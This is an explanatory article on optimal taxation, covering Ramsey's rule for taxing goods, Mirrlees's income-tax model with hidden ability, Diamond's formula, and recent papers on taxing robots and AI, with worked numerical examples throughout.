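# Optimal taxation from Ramsey, Mirrlees and Saez, and what an algorithm could do with it

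## What a tax designer has to decide

Optimal tax theory studies how a government should raise money and redistribute income, given that people change their behaviour when taxes change and that the government cannot see everything about them. Most advanced economies take between 35% and 50% of national income in tax, according to the survey *Optimal Labor Income Taxation* (Piketty and Saez, 2012). Frank Ramsey began the theory in 1927 with a rule for taxing goods. James Mirrlees extended it to incomes in 1971, for a government that can observe what people earn but not what they could earn. In 2001 Emmanuel Saez restated the answer in quantities that economists can estimate from data. Researchers and tax authorities have since begun to give parts of the work to algorithms. Economists usually call whoever or whatever chooses the tax rules the planner, which may be a parliament, an official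 or a piece of software.

### Why a tax costs more than it raises

Suppose the barbers in a town will give any number of haircuts at £10 each. At that price people want 100 haircuts a week, and they want ten fewer for every pound the price goes up. If the council taxes each haircut £2, the price rises to £12, customers buy 80 haircuts a week, and the council collects £160.

The customers lose more than £160. Those who still come pay an extra £160 in total, which goes to the council. But 20 haircuts no longer happen. The customers who stopped coming would have paid between £10 and £12 for a haircut that costs £10 to supply, so each lost haircut was worth on average about £1 more than it cost. These customers therefore lose £20 of benefit that nobody else gains. Economists call this the deadweight loss of the tax, which is the loss to taxpayers beyond the revenue raised, caused by changes in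 their behaviour.

| Tax per haircut | Haircuts sold | Revenue | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 80 | £160 | £20 |
| £4 | 60 | £240 | £80 |
| £5 | 50 | £250 | £125 |
| £6 | 40 | £240 | £180 |

Doubling the tax from £2 to £4 quadruples the loss. On a supply-and-demand diagram the loss is a triangle, with the tax as its height and the fall in sales as its base, and a higher tax stretches both. The size of the base depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. Here it starts at 1, because a 10% price rise cuts sales by 10%. With elasticity e, initial price P, initial quantity Q and tax t, sales fall by e × Q × t/P, and half the base times the height gives

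deadweight loss = ½ × e × (Q/P) × t².

Econlib's *Deadweight loss from taxes is proportional to the square of the tax* has the same algebra for a flat supply curve like the barbers'. The rule is only approximate because real demand curves bend, and if supply slopes upwards, sellers bear part of the loss. It still implies that spreading a tax over more services can reduce the loss. To raise £240 from haircuts alone, the council must charge £4 per haircut, which destroys £80 of benefit. If the town has a second service with identical demand, a tax of about £1.39 on each raises the same £240 and destroys about £19 in total.

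The English window tax, which ran from 1696 to 1851, is a real example of deadweight loss. Under the schedule of 1747, a house with nine windows or fewer owed no window tax, while a house with ten owed sixpence on each of the ten. Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected the tax records of 496 houses from the following decade. Of these, 18.8% had exactly nine windows, while only 4.2% had eight and 4.2% had ten. They then simulated 1,000 households, tuned to match the records, and estimated the deadweight loss at 13.4% of revenue. Raising one more dollar through higher rates would have added 23 cents of deadweight loss. The square rule also predicts a greater loss on the last dollar than on the average one, although the jumps in the schedule complicate the comparison. A household that bricked up its tenth window paid no window tax, so its whole burden was deadweight loss. The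 loss estimates are rough, since Oates and Schwab had no outside evidence to check their elasticity of 0.149. The estimates also count only what occupants would have paid for their windows, which leaves out any typhus that spread from an unventilated house to the rest of the town.

### Rates, responses and lump sums

An income tax works in the same way, with work in place of haircuts. T(z) is the tax owed at income z, and it is negative for someone who receives a transfer. The marginal tax rate, T′(z), is the share of the next pound that goes in tax, and the average rate is T(z)/z. In an example from the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The Economic Approach to Tax Design*, the first £10,000 of income is tax-free and the rest is taxed at 20%. Someone on £20,000 and someone on £100,000 both face a marginal rate of 20%, but their average rates are 10% and 18%. The marginal rate is the relevant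 one for a person deciding whether to work an extra shift. For a person deciding whether to work at all, it is the participation tax rate, [T(z) − T(0)]/z, which also counts the benefits lost on taking the job. Someone who gives up £6,000 of benefits and pays £2,000 of tax to take a £16,000 job faces a participation rate of 50%.

The elasticity of taxable income measures how much taxable income responds to a change in the share of extra income that people keep. If the marginal rate rises from 20% to 28%, that share falls from 80% to 72%, a drop of one tenth. With an elasticity of 0.25, taxable income then falls by about 2.5%.

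That number combines two opposing effects. A tax makes people poorer, which pushes them to work more (the income effect), and it makes an hour of work pay less, which pushes them to work less (the substitution effect). Only the substitution effect is wasteful, because it comes from the tax distorting what an hour of work pays. Many formulas therefore use the compensated elasticity, which measures the response after removing the income effect.

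A lump-sum tax is one that taxpayers cannot alter through their choices. It has an income effect but no substitution effect, so it causes no deadweight loss. If efficiency were all that mattered, the planner could charge everyone the same amount. Margaret Thatcher's government tried something close to this in Britain in 1989 with the community charge, or poll tax. The public hated it, and the anger helped to end Thatcher's time in office (Mankiw, Weinzierl and Yagan 2009, *Optimal Taxation in Theory and Practice*). Her successor's government then abolished the charge. A flat charge takes a far larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, and the planner needs an objective to say how much that matters.

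### Adding up people's well-being

The planner's objective is a social welfare function, which combines everyone's well-being ("utility" in economics) into one number. The utilitarian version adds the utilities up. It favours some redistribution, since an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The Rawlsian version, after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst-off person. A general form covers both:

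social welfare = Σ ωᵢ G(uᵢ),

where uᵢ is person i's utility, ωᵢ is a weight attached to that person, and G is a rising function that flattens out as utility grows. The faster G flattens, the more the planner cares about people at the bottom, and the Rawlsian case is the extreme. With equal ωᵢ and a straight line for G, the utilitarian sum comes back.

Tax formulas mostly use something narrower, the welfare weight g. This is the value society puts on one more pound for a given person, relative to one more pound of public revenue. It is defined as gᵢ = ωᵢ G′(uᵢ) × (∂uᵢ/∂cᵢ) / p, where cᵢ is consumption and p is the value of a pound of public revenue. A weight of 1.5 means that the planner would give up £1.50 of revenue to give that person £1.

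Some governments publish numbers of this kind. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British guide to appraising public spending, has a formula for a group's weight: national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. A group on half the median gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. The idea is the same as the g of tax theory, except that these weights are relative to the median household rather than to public revenue. The power of 1.3 is an estimate of how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for a closely related number when discounting future benefits, and cites estimates as high as 1.5. The poorer group's weight would be 2 with a power of 1.0 and about 2.8 with 1.5.

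Disagreement about the weights matters mainly because people can respond to taxes by changing how much they work. Francis Edgeworth found in 1897 that if incomes were fixed, a utilitarian planner would tax away all income and share it out equally, and Piketty and Saez note that a Rawlsian planner would do the same.

### Two people of unequal ability

Suppose Ada can earn £20 an hour and Ben £10. Each has 80 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, and each has utility equal to the logarithm of consumption plus the logarithm of leisure hours. Without taxes each works 40 hours, so Ada lives on £800 and Ben on £400.

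A utilitarian planner who knows both hourly wages charges Ada a lump sum of £400 and gives it to Ben. Ada, now poorer, works 50 hours and earns £1,000. Ben works 20 hours and earns £200. Both consume £600, and there is no deadweight loss because neither faces a marginal tax rate. Economists call this the first best, the best outcome with full information. Oddly, the abler person ends up worse off, since Ada consumes the same amount as Ben but has half his leisure. Mankiw and colleagues describe this result as typical when utility adds up in this way. A Rawlsian planner would transfer only about £194, which would leave the two equally well off.

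Now suppose the planner can see what Ada and Ben earn but not their hourly wages or their hours. The closest it can come to the first scheme is a rule based on earnings, under which anyone who earns £1,000 pays £400 and anyone who earns £200 receives £400. But Ada can earn £200 in ten hours. She would still consume £600 and would have 70 hours of leisure instead of 30, so she chooses to work less. Both then claim the transfer, and nobody pays the tax that would fund it.

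Any workable tax must therefore satisfy an incentive constraint, meaning that nobody gains by acting like a different type of person. The second best is the best outcome possible given what the planner cannot observe or tax, and it can be far from the first best. If the planner must use a flat tax on earnings and share the proceeds equally, the best utilitarian rate for Ada and Ben is about 17%, which moves only £34 a week from her to him. More flexible schedules can do better, and Mirrlees found the general method for designing them.

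Hidden ability may not fully explain why governments tax income. Piketty and Saez point out that a planner could use many traits that correlate with earning ability, but real tax systems use hardly any of them.

### What an algorithm could be asked to do

This is already an optimisation problem. The planner picks the schedule T to maximise Σ ωᵢ G(uᵢ), subject to raising a required revenue E, while each person picks the income that suits them best under T. VoxEU's *Principles of tax design, public policy and beyond* quotes Mirrlees describing his method as "to agree upon objectives, discover what is possible and optimize". *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) keeps the same objective and revenue requirement but has AI agents make the taxpayers' choices. A computer can solve such a problem quickly, but the inputs are hard to determine. Economists disagree about elasticities, especially those of high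 earners. They also cannot observe the distribution of ability. Mankiw and colleagues found that two standard curves fitted the available data on high American wages almost equally well, yet simulations based on one or the other have given opposite results on whether tax rates should rise or fall at the top. The list of possible taxes changes too, since governments could not tax individual incomes before they could observe them. The planner also has to choose a welfare function, and data cannot settle that choice.

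An algorithm might do three different jobs here. The first is to apply a written rule, for instance by working out that someone on £20,000 owes £2,000 under the schedule with the £10,000 allowance. The law has already fixed the answer, so any mistake is about the law or the facts. Applying a rule can still take judgment, such as deciding what counts as a window. In 1848 a Cambridge professor paid window tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

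Searching for the best rule under a given objective is harder, because the planner can't look up the answer in the law. The calculation that produced 17% for Ada and Ben was a small search of this kind. Its result is right only if the wages and tastes used in it are right. A real planner would have to estimate them, or try different rates and watch what people do.

A tax designer must also choose the objective. Even a fully informed planner couldn't work out from Ada's and Ben's wages and tastes whether to move £400 or £194. Someone has to tell an optimising program what to maximise, according to Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines*. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that those who control the data and computing power now make that choice for most AI systems, and that the people affected should have a say in it. Autor (2026),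 reviewing Kasy's book, expects many readers to resist the remedies but agrees that ordinary citizens can judge what a system maximises, from what data and over which choices.

People can also choose an objective without noticing. A council that tells a program to raise as much money as possible from haircuts will end up with a tax of £5, which raises £250 and wastes £125. Telling it to raise as much as possible from a flat income tax, with the proceeds paid out equally, implies a strong moral position. Piketty and Saez show that a Rawlsian planner would want the same thing if the worst-off person earns nothing, which means giving everybody who has a job a welfare weight of zero.

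## 1927 to 1971: Ramsey's rule for taxing goods

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, got his tax problem from the economist A. C. Pigou: if a government must raise a fixed sum by taxing only goods, and every such tax distorts what people buy, which rates leave people best off? Ramsey published his answer in 1927 as *A Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*. Pigou put it in a textbook the following year, but it had little influence on public finance for several decades. *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (Stiglitz, 2014) credits Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees with bringing it into modern public finance in 1971.

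In Ramsey's model, one representative consumer stands for everybody. Each tax is linear, meaning it adds the same amount to the price of every unit of a good, however many the consumer buys. The planner cannot use a lump-sum tax or tax leisure. In this model, a tax at one rate on all goods is equivalent to a tax on wages, because people buy goods with what they earn. Ramsey showed that a set of small, carefully chosen distortions usually does less harm than the single large one this tax creates, although some economists thought the tax must be best because it creates only one.

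### Equal cuts in every good

Producers of good i receive a price pᵢ, the tax is tᵢ, and the consumer pays qᵢ = pᵢ + tᵢ and buys a quantity xᵢ. The derivation uses compensated demand, which is what the consumer would buy if, after a price change, she were given just enough money to stay as well off as before. This leaves out the income effect. Sᵢⱼ is the change in compensated demand for good i when the price of good j rises by £1.

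Suppose the planner adds a penny to the tax on bread. To stay as well off, the consumer needs one more penny for each loaf she buys, or xᵢ pennies in all. The planner collects those xᵢ pennies but loses some revenue, because she now buys different amounts of every taxed good. The net gain in revenue is xᵢ + Σⱼ tⱼSⱼᵢ, where the sum is normally negative. If the loss took a larger share of the extra revenue for bread than for shoes, the planner could raise the same money at less cost by taxing bread a little less and shoes a little more. At the best rates the share must therefore be the same for every good:

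Σⱼ tⱼSⱼᵢ = −θxᵢ.

The common factor θ is larger when the government needs more money.

The last step uses Slutsky symmetry, a property of compensated demand. Adding a penny to the price of bread changes the demand for shoes by as much as adding a penny to the price of shoes changes the demand for bread, so Sⱼᵢ = Sᵢⱼ. Swapping the subscripts turns the left side into the change in demand for good i from all the taxes together, provided they are small. The best small taxes therefore cut the compensated demand for every good by the same proportion, θ. Ramsey also proved the result for larger taxes when utility is quadratic, which makes the demand curves straight lines.

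Equal cuts in quantities usually need unequal tax rates. The simplest case is one where each good's price affects only the demand for that good. Every Sᵢⱼ with i different from j is then zero, and the condition shrinks to tᵢSᵢᵢ = −θxᵢ. Writing eᵢ for the compensated elasticity of demand (as a positive number) gives the inverse-elasticity rule:

tᵢ/qᵢ = θ/eᵢ.

Suppose bread has an elasticity of 0.5 and restaurant meals have an elasticity of 2. If θ is 0.1, the tax is 20% of the consumer price of bread and 5% of the consumer price of a meal. Bread that costs £8 to supply sells for £10, and so does a meal that costs £9.50 to supply. Demand for each falls by about 10%, since 0.5 × 20% and 2 × 5% are both 10%. Two services with identical demand, like those in the town that taxed haircuts, should be taxed at the same rate.

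Marcel Boiteux reached the same rule in 1956, apparently without knowing Ramsey's work, when he asked how a regulated utility should set prices to cover its fixed costs. The utility should charge the largest margins where customers respond least to price. As Stiglitz notes, a monopolist selling several products would set prices in a similar pattern, which led some economists to think better of monopolies. But a monopolist has no reason to consider which customers are poor, or how its prices affect tax revenue.

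### Jam, fishing and leisure

The inverse-elasticity rule can be badly wrong when goods are related. Ramsey's example was sugar and damsons, small sour plums that people make into jam. A tax on sugar may reduce the consumption of damsons by a larger proportion than the consumption of sugar, and the planner may then need to subsidise damsons so that consumption of both falls by the same proportion.

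Suppose a household buys 100 kilos of sugar and 10 kilos of damsons a year, each at £1 a kilo before tax. A 10p tax on sugar cuts the household's purchases by 10 kilos of sugar and 1.5 kilos of damsons. A 10p tax on damsons cuts them by 1.5 kilos of sugar (by symmetry) and 1 kilo of damsons. Both goods have an own-price elasticity of 1, so a planner who used only those elasticities would tax each at 10p. To cut both quantities by 10%, the planner has to tax sugar at about 11p and subsidise damsons by about 6.5p. For the same revenue, the pair of 10p taxes causes about a quarter more deadweight loss than this combination.

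Leisure matters in the same way, because the planner can't tax it. W. J. Corlett and D. C. Hague worked out the consequence in 1953 for an economy with two taxable goods. By Stiglitz's account, they did not fully realise that they were solving a special case of Ramsey's problem. The price of an hour of leisure is the wage that a person gives up to enjoy it. Let eᵢ₀ be the percentage change in compensated demand for good i when the wage rises by 1%, and let A be the sum of the two goods' own-price elasticities. Ramsey's condition then gives

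(t₁/q₁) / (t₂/q₂) = (A − e₁₀) / (A − e₂₀).

A good that people use in their free time has a low or negative eᵢ₀, so its rate should be higher. If fishing tackle and work clothes both have an own-price elasticity of 1, but a 1% rise in wages cuts demand for tackle by 0.2% and raises demand for work clothes by 0.6%, the rate on tackle should be 2.2/1.4 (nearly 1.6) times the rate on clothes. If people always used a good in fixed proportion to their leisure, taxing the good would be the same as taxing leisure.

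This result also explains why taxing all goods at the same rate is not necessarily neutral. Equal rates don't change the price of bread relative to tackle, but they make every good more expensive relative to an hour off work.

### Sparing what the poor buy

Stiglitz calls the advice to tax necessities heavily "distinctly unpleasant", since poor households spend much of their money on things like bread and cannot easily cut back. Ramsey explicitly set distribution aside, but the case for taxing goods at all rests on differences between people that his model leaves out. If everyone were identical, an equal lump-sum tax would be both fair and efficient, and there would be no need to tax goods.

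Diamond put them back in 1975 with the many-person Ramsey rule. The derivation is nearly the same, except that a penny on the price of bread now costs each household a different amount, and the planner values each household's loss by its own weight. Let bₕ be household h's welfare weight g plus the extra goods tax that the household would pay if it had one more pound to spend. The cut in compensated demand for good i should then be

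1 − Σₕ bₕ × (household h's share of purchases of good i).

The second term is the average weight of the people who buy the good. If they are mostly poor, their average weight is high and the cut should be small.

Take a poorer household with b = 1.1 and a richer one with b = 0.8, and keep the earlier elasticities.

| | Bread | Restaurant meals |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.5 | 2 |
| Tax as a share of consumer price, one consumer | 20% | 5% |
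| Share bought by the poorer household | 60% | 20% |
| Average weight of buyers | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Best cut in demand | 2% | 14% |
| Tax as a share of consumer price, two households | 4% | 7% |

Meals now have a higher tax rate than bread, even though demand for them is four times as elastic. How far the rates move depends on the weights.

Actual taxes on goods follow Ramsey only loosely. Selim's *On Policy Relevance of Ramsey Tax Rules* (2007) defends the rules as a guiding principle, and points out that governments with a mostly uniform value-added tax (VAT) still treat some goods differently. Britain at the time charged 17.5% on most goods, nothing on food, books and children's clothes, and a heavy extra duty on cigarettes. The cigarette duty fits the inverse-elasticity rule, although concern for smokers' health would justify it too. The zero rate on food is hard to reconcile with that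 rule and looks much closer to Diamond's. Selim attributes the single rate on most other goods mainly to the cost of administering many rates. There is also a theoretical argument from 1976 that a government with a good income tax may not need different rates on goods at all.

### Why a planner should leave production alone

In 1971, Diamond and Mirrlees placed Ramsey's problem in a full model of an economy, with many goods, many firms and constant returns to scale, so that firms make no pure profits. The planner could put a linear tax on any commodity but could not use lump-sum taxes. They showed that the equal-proportion rule still holds at the margin even when the government needs a lot of money, so it does not depend on Ramsey's assumption that taxes are small. They also showed that taxes should fall only on what consumers buy and sell, so that they never interfere with how firms produce.

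A baker might be able to make a loaf with £1 of flour and £1 of labour, or with 70p of flour and £1.40 of labour. The second method costs 10p more. A 50% tax on flour raises the cost of the first method to £2.50 and the second to £2.45, so the baker switches to the second. The loaf sells for £2.45 and the government gets 35p. If the government taxed the loaf instead, it could collect 45p at the same shop price, because the baker would keep using the first method and wouldn't waste the extra 10p.

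The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose that under the best possible taxes firms were wasting resources, so that they could produce a little more of every good without any more labour or materials. The planner could then cut the tax on something everybody buys, which would lower its price to consumers and make everyone better off. Demand would shift slightly, but firms could meet it by wasting less. So the original taxes were not the best possible.

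The proof requires that the planner can change each consumer price separately, by taxing every final good and every kind of labour. It also requires that there are no pure profits or that the planner taxes them fully. If households received some profits, a change in the prices firms receive would change household incomes, and the planner could no longer adjust production without affecting consumer demand.

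Under these assumptions, a planner should avoid taxes on materials that firms buy from one another, and tariffs that shift production towards goods made at home. VAT follows the same principle by refunding businesses the tax on their purchases. But Partha Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed in work published in 1971 and 1972 that this conclusion can fail when the planner's choice of taxes is limited. For example, the planner would ideally tax car journeys but cannot observe them well. It may be best to tax petrol, an input to those journeys, even though this distorts how people produce their own transport. Governments of developing countries often cannot tax food that farmers sell to each other, so a tax on fertiliser or imported tractors may be worth the inefficiency.

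Profits change the rates on final goods as well. Ramsey's own version of the inverse-elasticity rule had a term for supply, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz extended it to an economy that taxes pure profits at a rate τ:

t/p = θ × [1/(elasticity of demand) + (1 − τ)/(elasticity of supply)].

For restaurant meals with a demand elasticity of 2, a supply elasticity of 1 and θ held at 0.1, the tax should be 15% of the producer price if profits are untaxed, 10% if the government takes half of them and 5% if it takes them all. The rate falls as the government's share of profits rises because the tax on meals shrinks restaurants' profits, which reduces the government's revenue from them. A government can't simply tax all profits, since part of what looks like profit is the reward for an owner's effort.

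### Whether to tax robots

Robots and AI systems are inputs to production, so Diamond and Mirrlees's result implies that the planner should not tax them. Most of the recent argument about automation is about whether the assumptions of that result hold. The weakest assumption is probably that the planner can tax every kind of labour separately. An income tax treats £30,000 earned from routine clerical work the same as £30,000 earned from design, even if machines are pushing down pay only in clerical work. A tax on machines can then substitute for the missing subsidy to routine work, much as the tax on petrol substitutes for a tax on journeys.

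Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, studied this with a model of the American economy in which robots get steadily cheaper and young people choose their skills. They found that the best policy taxes robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Once those workers retire, the best rate is zero. The tax helps by raising routine workers' wages, so it is useless when machines do all the routine work.

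In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derived formulas for taxes on new technology that don't require a complete model of the economy. The formulas use quantities that economists can estimate, chiefly the effect of a technology on wages at each point of the distribution. In one of their examples, the best tax on robots falls as automation deepens, even though inequality is rising, so a planner can't infer the right tax from the amount of inequality alone.

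In more recent papers, the answer also depends on who can change jobs and when. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) treats AI separately from older machinery because AI replaces cognitive work, and concludes that taxing it becomes optimal when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Their option to switch creates an incentive constraint like the one that stopped the planner from taxing Ada. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the optimal robot tax is zero in its baseline case. This is consistent with the temporary tax of Guerreiro and colleagues, because the paper compares long-run outcomes and leaves out the years when workers cannot change jobs.

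The planner may also be able to respond through the income tax. Kleven and Zidar (2026), in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*, model automation as machines taking over tasks. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, summarise Kleven and Zidar's finding as a case for more progressive taxes on labour, but object that the framework leaves out public services. Those services affect how much money the planner needs, which Ramsey took as given. In Bastani and colleagues' own simulation for the European Union, automation raises output by 12%, yet at unchanged tax rates the government deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of value added. This happens because income shifts towards capital, which European governments tax more lightly than labour, and because people want more health care and education as they get richer. If governments instead held the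 real quantity of public services fixed, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. The simulation does not solve for the best taxes, but it suggests that an optimal-tax model should not assume that the revenue requirement stays the same under automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue for an automation tax on grounds other than redistribution. In their model, a firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings in wages but bears only part of the resulting fall in consumer spending, because the laid-off workers were also other firms' customers. Firms therefore automate more than is good even for their own shareholders, and a tax can correct this by the same logic as a charge on pollution. The argument requires workers to lose jobs faster than they can find new ones, so it weakens if they soon find work elsewhere.

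All these proposals need an official to decide what counts as automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics have long found robot taxes hard to define and administer. An official can easily count the robotic arms in a car factory, but would find it much harder to distinguish software that lets three accountants do the work of five from software that makes them better at their jobs. A firm would have good reason to claim its software was the second kind to avoid the tax.

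### Running Ramsey's rule on a computer

For 100 goods, Ramsey's equal-proportion condition is a set of 100 linear equations in the 100 unknown taxes. To solve them, a program would need every Sᵢⱼ, and symmetry only reduces the number of separate responses from 10,000 to 5,050. Of these, 100 are responses of a good's demand to its own price. The other 4,950 are cross-effects like the one between sugar and damsons, which turned a 10p tax into a subsidy.

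Most of these cross-effects are small and difficult to measure. Prices tend to move together, and a change in a uniform VAT moves nearly all of them at once, so it provides little evidence about any single pair of goods. Ramsey himself thought his most general results "too complicated to be worth setting down in the absence of practical data". Stiglitz, writing 87 years later, still found little information about many of the parameters that the newer formulas require. The many-person rule also requires knowing who buys what, but household spending surveys can supply much of that.

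Economists usually deal with missing cross-effects by assuming a convenient mathematical form for people's tastes, but that assumption can determine the recommended tax rates regardless of the data. Selim notes that uniform taxes are optimal when tastes are homothetic and separable, which roughly means that people divide their spending among goods in the same way whatever their income and however much they work. A program that assumes this will recommend equal rates for bread and fishing tackle no matter what people buy.

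Stiglitz's verdict on Ramsey is mixed. The equal-proportion rule still holds for large taxes and in a full model of the economy. Ramsey also claimed that if the planner could not change the tax on some goods, the rule would still apply to the rest. This holds only when demand for the goods whose taxes can be changed does not depend on the prices of the others. The case for high rates on necessities failed once economists took account of distribution. Stiglitz thinks the rules have little direct use in advanced countries, which can use progressive income taxes, and are most relevant in developing ones, where such taxes raise much less. Even there, a planner would have to allow for untaxed rural markets and for workers and capital that can leave the country.

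## 1971: Mirrlees and the taxation of hidden ability

A government that can record incomes can set a different tax at every level of income, which makes an income tax more flexible than Ramsey's taxes on goods. In 1970 people argued a great deal about what those taxes should be, but they had "virtually no relevant economic theory to appeal to", as Mirrlees wrote in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971).

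In Mirrlees's model, people differ only in their productivity n, the value of what they produce in an hour. Someone who works l hours earns z = nl and consumes what is left after tax, c = z − T(z). Everyone has the same utility function, which rises with consumption and falls with work. As with Ada and Ben, the planner sees each person's earnings but not their productivity or hours. It also knows how many people have each level of productivity.

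Mirrlees's planner has to find an entire income tax schedule, T(z), rather than one tax rate for each good as Ramsey's did. Each change in the schedule alters how much many people decide to earn.

### Asking people how able they are

It is easier to begin with an interview than with a tax. Suppose the planner asks all the taxpayers for their productivity and, for each answer n, assigns an income to earn, z(n), and an amount to consume, c(n). People will tell the truth only if nobody prefers the pair meant for someone else. For any two productivities n and m, this requires

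u(c(n), z(n)/n) ≥ u(c(m), z(m)/n).

The right-hand side is the utility of a person of productivity n who claims to be an m. She gets m's consumption and has to earn m's income, which takes her z(m)/n hours. These inequalities are the incentive constraints.

The revelation principle, a result from game theory, implies that the planner loses nothing by considering only schemes like the interview. Under any other scheme, however complicated, each type ends up with some income and consumption. The planner can instead ask people their type and assign them the same pairs directly. Anyone who could gain by lying could also have gained under the original scheme by behaving like the other type, and she chose not to. The argument assumes that the planner keeps its word. Mankiw and colleagues note that researchers in this tradition have mostly avoided cases where the planner cannot commit to a future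 policy.

That still leaves one constraint for every pair of types. Mirrlees reduced the number with an assumption that economists now call single crossing: at any given income and consumption, a more productive person needs less extra consumption in return for earning one more pound. It follows that more productive people never earn less than less productive people. Paradisi (2016) explains in *Mirrlees Taxation* that the planner then only has to make sure that earnings rise with ability and that nobody gains by imitating a slightly different type. Mirrlees showed that his version of the assumption holds whenever people would consume more if their wage rose and there were no taxes, which he thought was true of all but a few people.

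Tax offices don't hold such interviews, and they don't need to, because a published tax schedule T(z) can replace them. According to the taxation principle, a planner can bring about a set of pairs with such a schedule if and only if the pairs satisfy the incentive constraints. Since everyone faces the same schedule, anyone can earn what another type earns and pay the same tax, so if they all still choose their own pair, the constraints hold. Conversely, if the constraints hold, the planner can set the tax at each assigned income to z(n) − c(n) and set a prohibitive tax at every other income. People then choose from the same list of pairs as in the interview.

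Bierbrauer (2010), in *On the Optimality of Optimal Income Taxation*, credits the proof of the taxation principle to Peter Hammond and Roger Guesnerie. Jean-Charles Rochet also used the name in *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (1985). Outside taxation, *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals* (2026) uses the principle to design a menu of contracts that pay people for referrals.

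### A population of two types

Suppose half the population has productivity 1 and the other half has productivity 2. Utility is c − l²/2, where c is consumption and l is labor, so there are no income effects. A person with productivity n who earns z = nl has utility c − z²/(2n²). The planner gives the low type a welfare weight of 1.5 and the high type a weight of 0.5, and raises revenue only to redistribute it. Without taxes, both types work until the effort of earning slightly more would lower their utility as much as the extra consumption would raise it, so the low type earns 1 and the high type earns 4.

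A planner who could see productivity would take from the high type until they had nothing left to consume, since each pound is worth 50p to the person who loses it and £1.50 to the person who gets it.

Redistribution has to stop much sooner when productivity is hidden. Suppose the high type pays t, the low type receives t, and they go on earning 4 and 1. The high type has utility 4 − t − 2. If she earned 1 instead, she would need only half a unit of labour, and her utility would be 1 + t − 1/8. She starts to imitate the low type once t exceeds 9/16, or about 0.56. So the high type's incentive constraint binds, while the low type's is far from binding because he would need four units of labour to earn 4.

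The planner can collect more by making the low type's pair less attractive to an imitator. Suppose it asks the low type to earn 0.99 instead of 1 and cuts his consumption by 0.01. He is about as well off as before, because the effort he saves is worth 0.01 to him. The planner's budget is unchanged, because output and consumption fall by the same amount. An imitator would also lose 0.01 of consumption, but she would save effort worth only 0.0025 to her, because she finds the work easier. Imitation becomes less attractive by 0.0075, so the planner can take that much more from the high type.

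Further cuts are more costly, because the low type gives up work that was worth doing. When he earns z, each small unit cut from his income destroys 1 − z of value and lets the planner collect another ¾z from the high type. A pound taken from her gains 0.5, since it is worth 1 as public revenue and 0.5 to her. The planner should therefore stop where

1 − z = 0.5 × ¾z,

which gives z = 8/11. At that income, another unit of earnings would cost the low type 8/11 in effort, so his marginal tax rate is 3/11, or about 27%. The high type still earns 4, at a marginal rate of zero. Nobody is tempted to imitate her, so discouraging her from working would waste output and relax no constraint. Her own constraint then fixes the transfer at 81/121, or about 0.67.

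| | No taxes | Largest transfer with the low type earning 1 | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low type earns | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| High type earns | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Transfer | 0 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Low type's utility | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| High type's utility | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Weighted welfare | 1.75 | 2.31 | 2.36 |

Most of the gain comes from the transfer that causes no distortion. Discouraging the low type from working adds only 0.05, though it makes him better off.

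To put this into practice, the planner could publish a tax schedule that gives 0.87 to anyone with no earnings and takes 3/11 of earnings up to 8/11. Just above that income, the marginal rate has to jump to at least 9/11, or the high type would rather earn a little over 8/11 than 4. The rate can then fall steadily to zero at 4. Under this schedule, the high type is indifferent between earning 4 and earning 8/11. Economists assume that she chooses 4, but to be sure, the planner could tax her a penny less at that income.

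### Diamond's three factors

When there are many types, the same trade-off applies at every level of ability. Diamond (1998), in *Optimal Income Taxation*, studied the case without income effects. Saez notes that Mirrlees's formula becomes much simpler in that case.

There are f(n)dn people whose productivity lies between n and n + dn, where f is the density of the ability distribution. If the planner has each of them work δ hours less and adjusts their consumption to leave them equally well off, each produces nδ less. Each person's consumption falls by (1 − T′)nδ, the value to them of the effort saved, so the loss is nT′δ per person.

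In return, the planner can charge everyone above them more, because imitation has become less attractive. The extra charge is (1 − T′)(1 + 1/e)δdn per person, where e is the elasticity of labour supply. The term 1/e appears because a low elasticity means that the last hour of work is much more unpleasant than the earlier ones. An abler imitator can skip some of that unpleasantness, so removing the hour takes away much of her advantage. Let F(n) be the share of people with productivity below n, and ḡ(n) the average welfare weight of those above. A pound taken from the people above gains 1 − ḡ(n), and there are 1 − F(n) of them. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives

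T′/(1 − T′) = (1 + 1/e) × (1 − ḡ(n)) × (1 − F(n))/(n f(n)).

The elasticity factor, 1 + 1/e, is large when people barely respond to taxes. It is 3 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 5 for an elasticity of 0.25.

The redistributive factor, 1 − ḡ(n), measures how much more the planner values a pound of revenue than a pound left with people of ability above n. It is zero at the bottom, where the people above n are the whole population and their average weight is 1. It rises with n if the planner cares less about people with higher ability. For a Rawlsian planner it is 1 everywhere above the bottom.

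The shape factor, (1 − F(n))/(n f(n)), divides the share of people with ability above n, who pay more tax when the marginal rate at n rises, by a measure of the output at risk. A high marginal rate at some income discourages work by people who earn about that much, but everyone who earns more also pays it on part of their income. A high rate is therefore most useful where few people earn about that much and many earn more.

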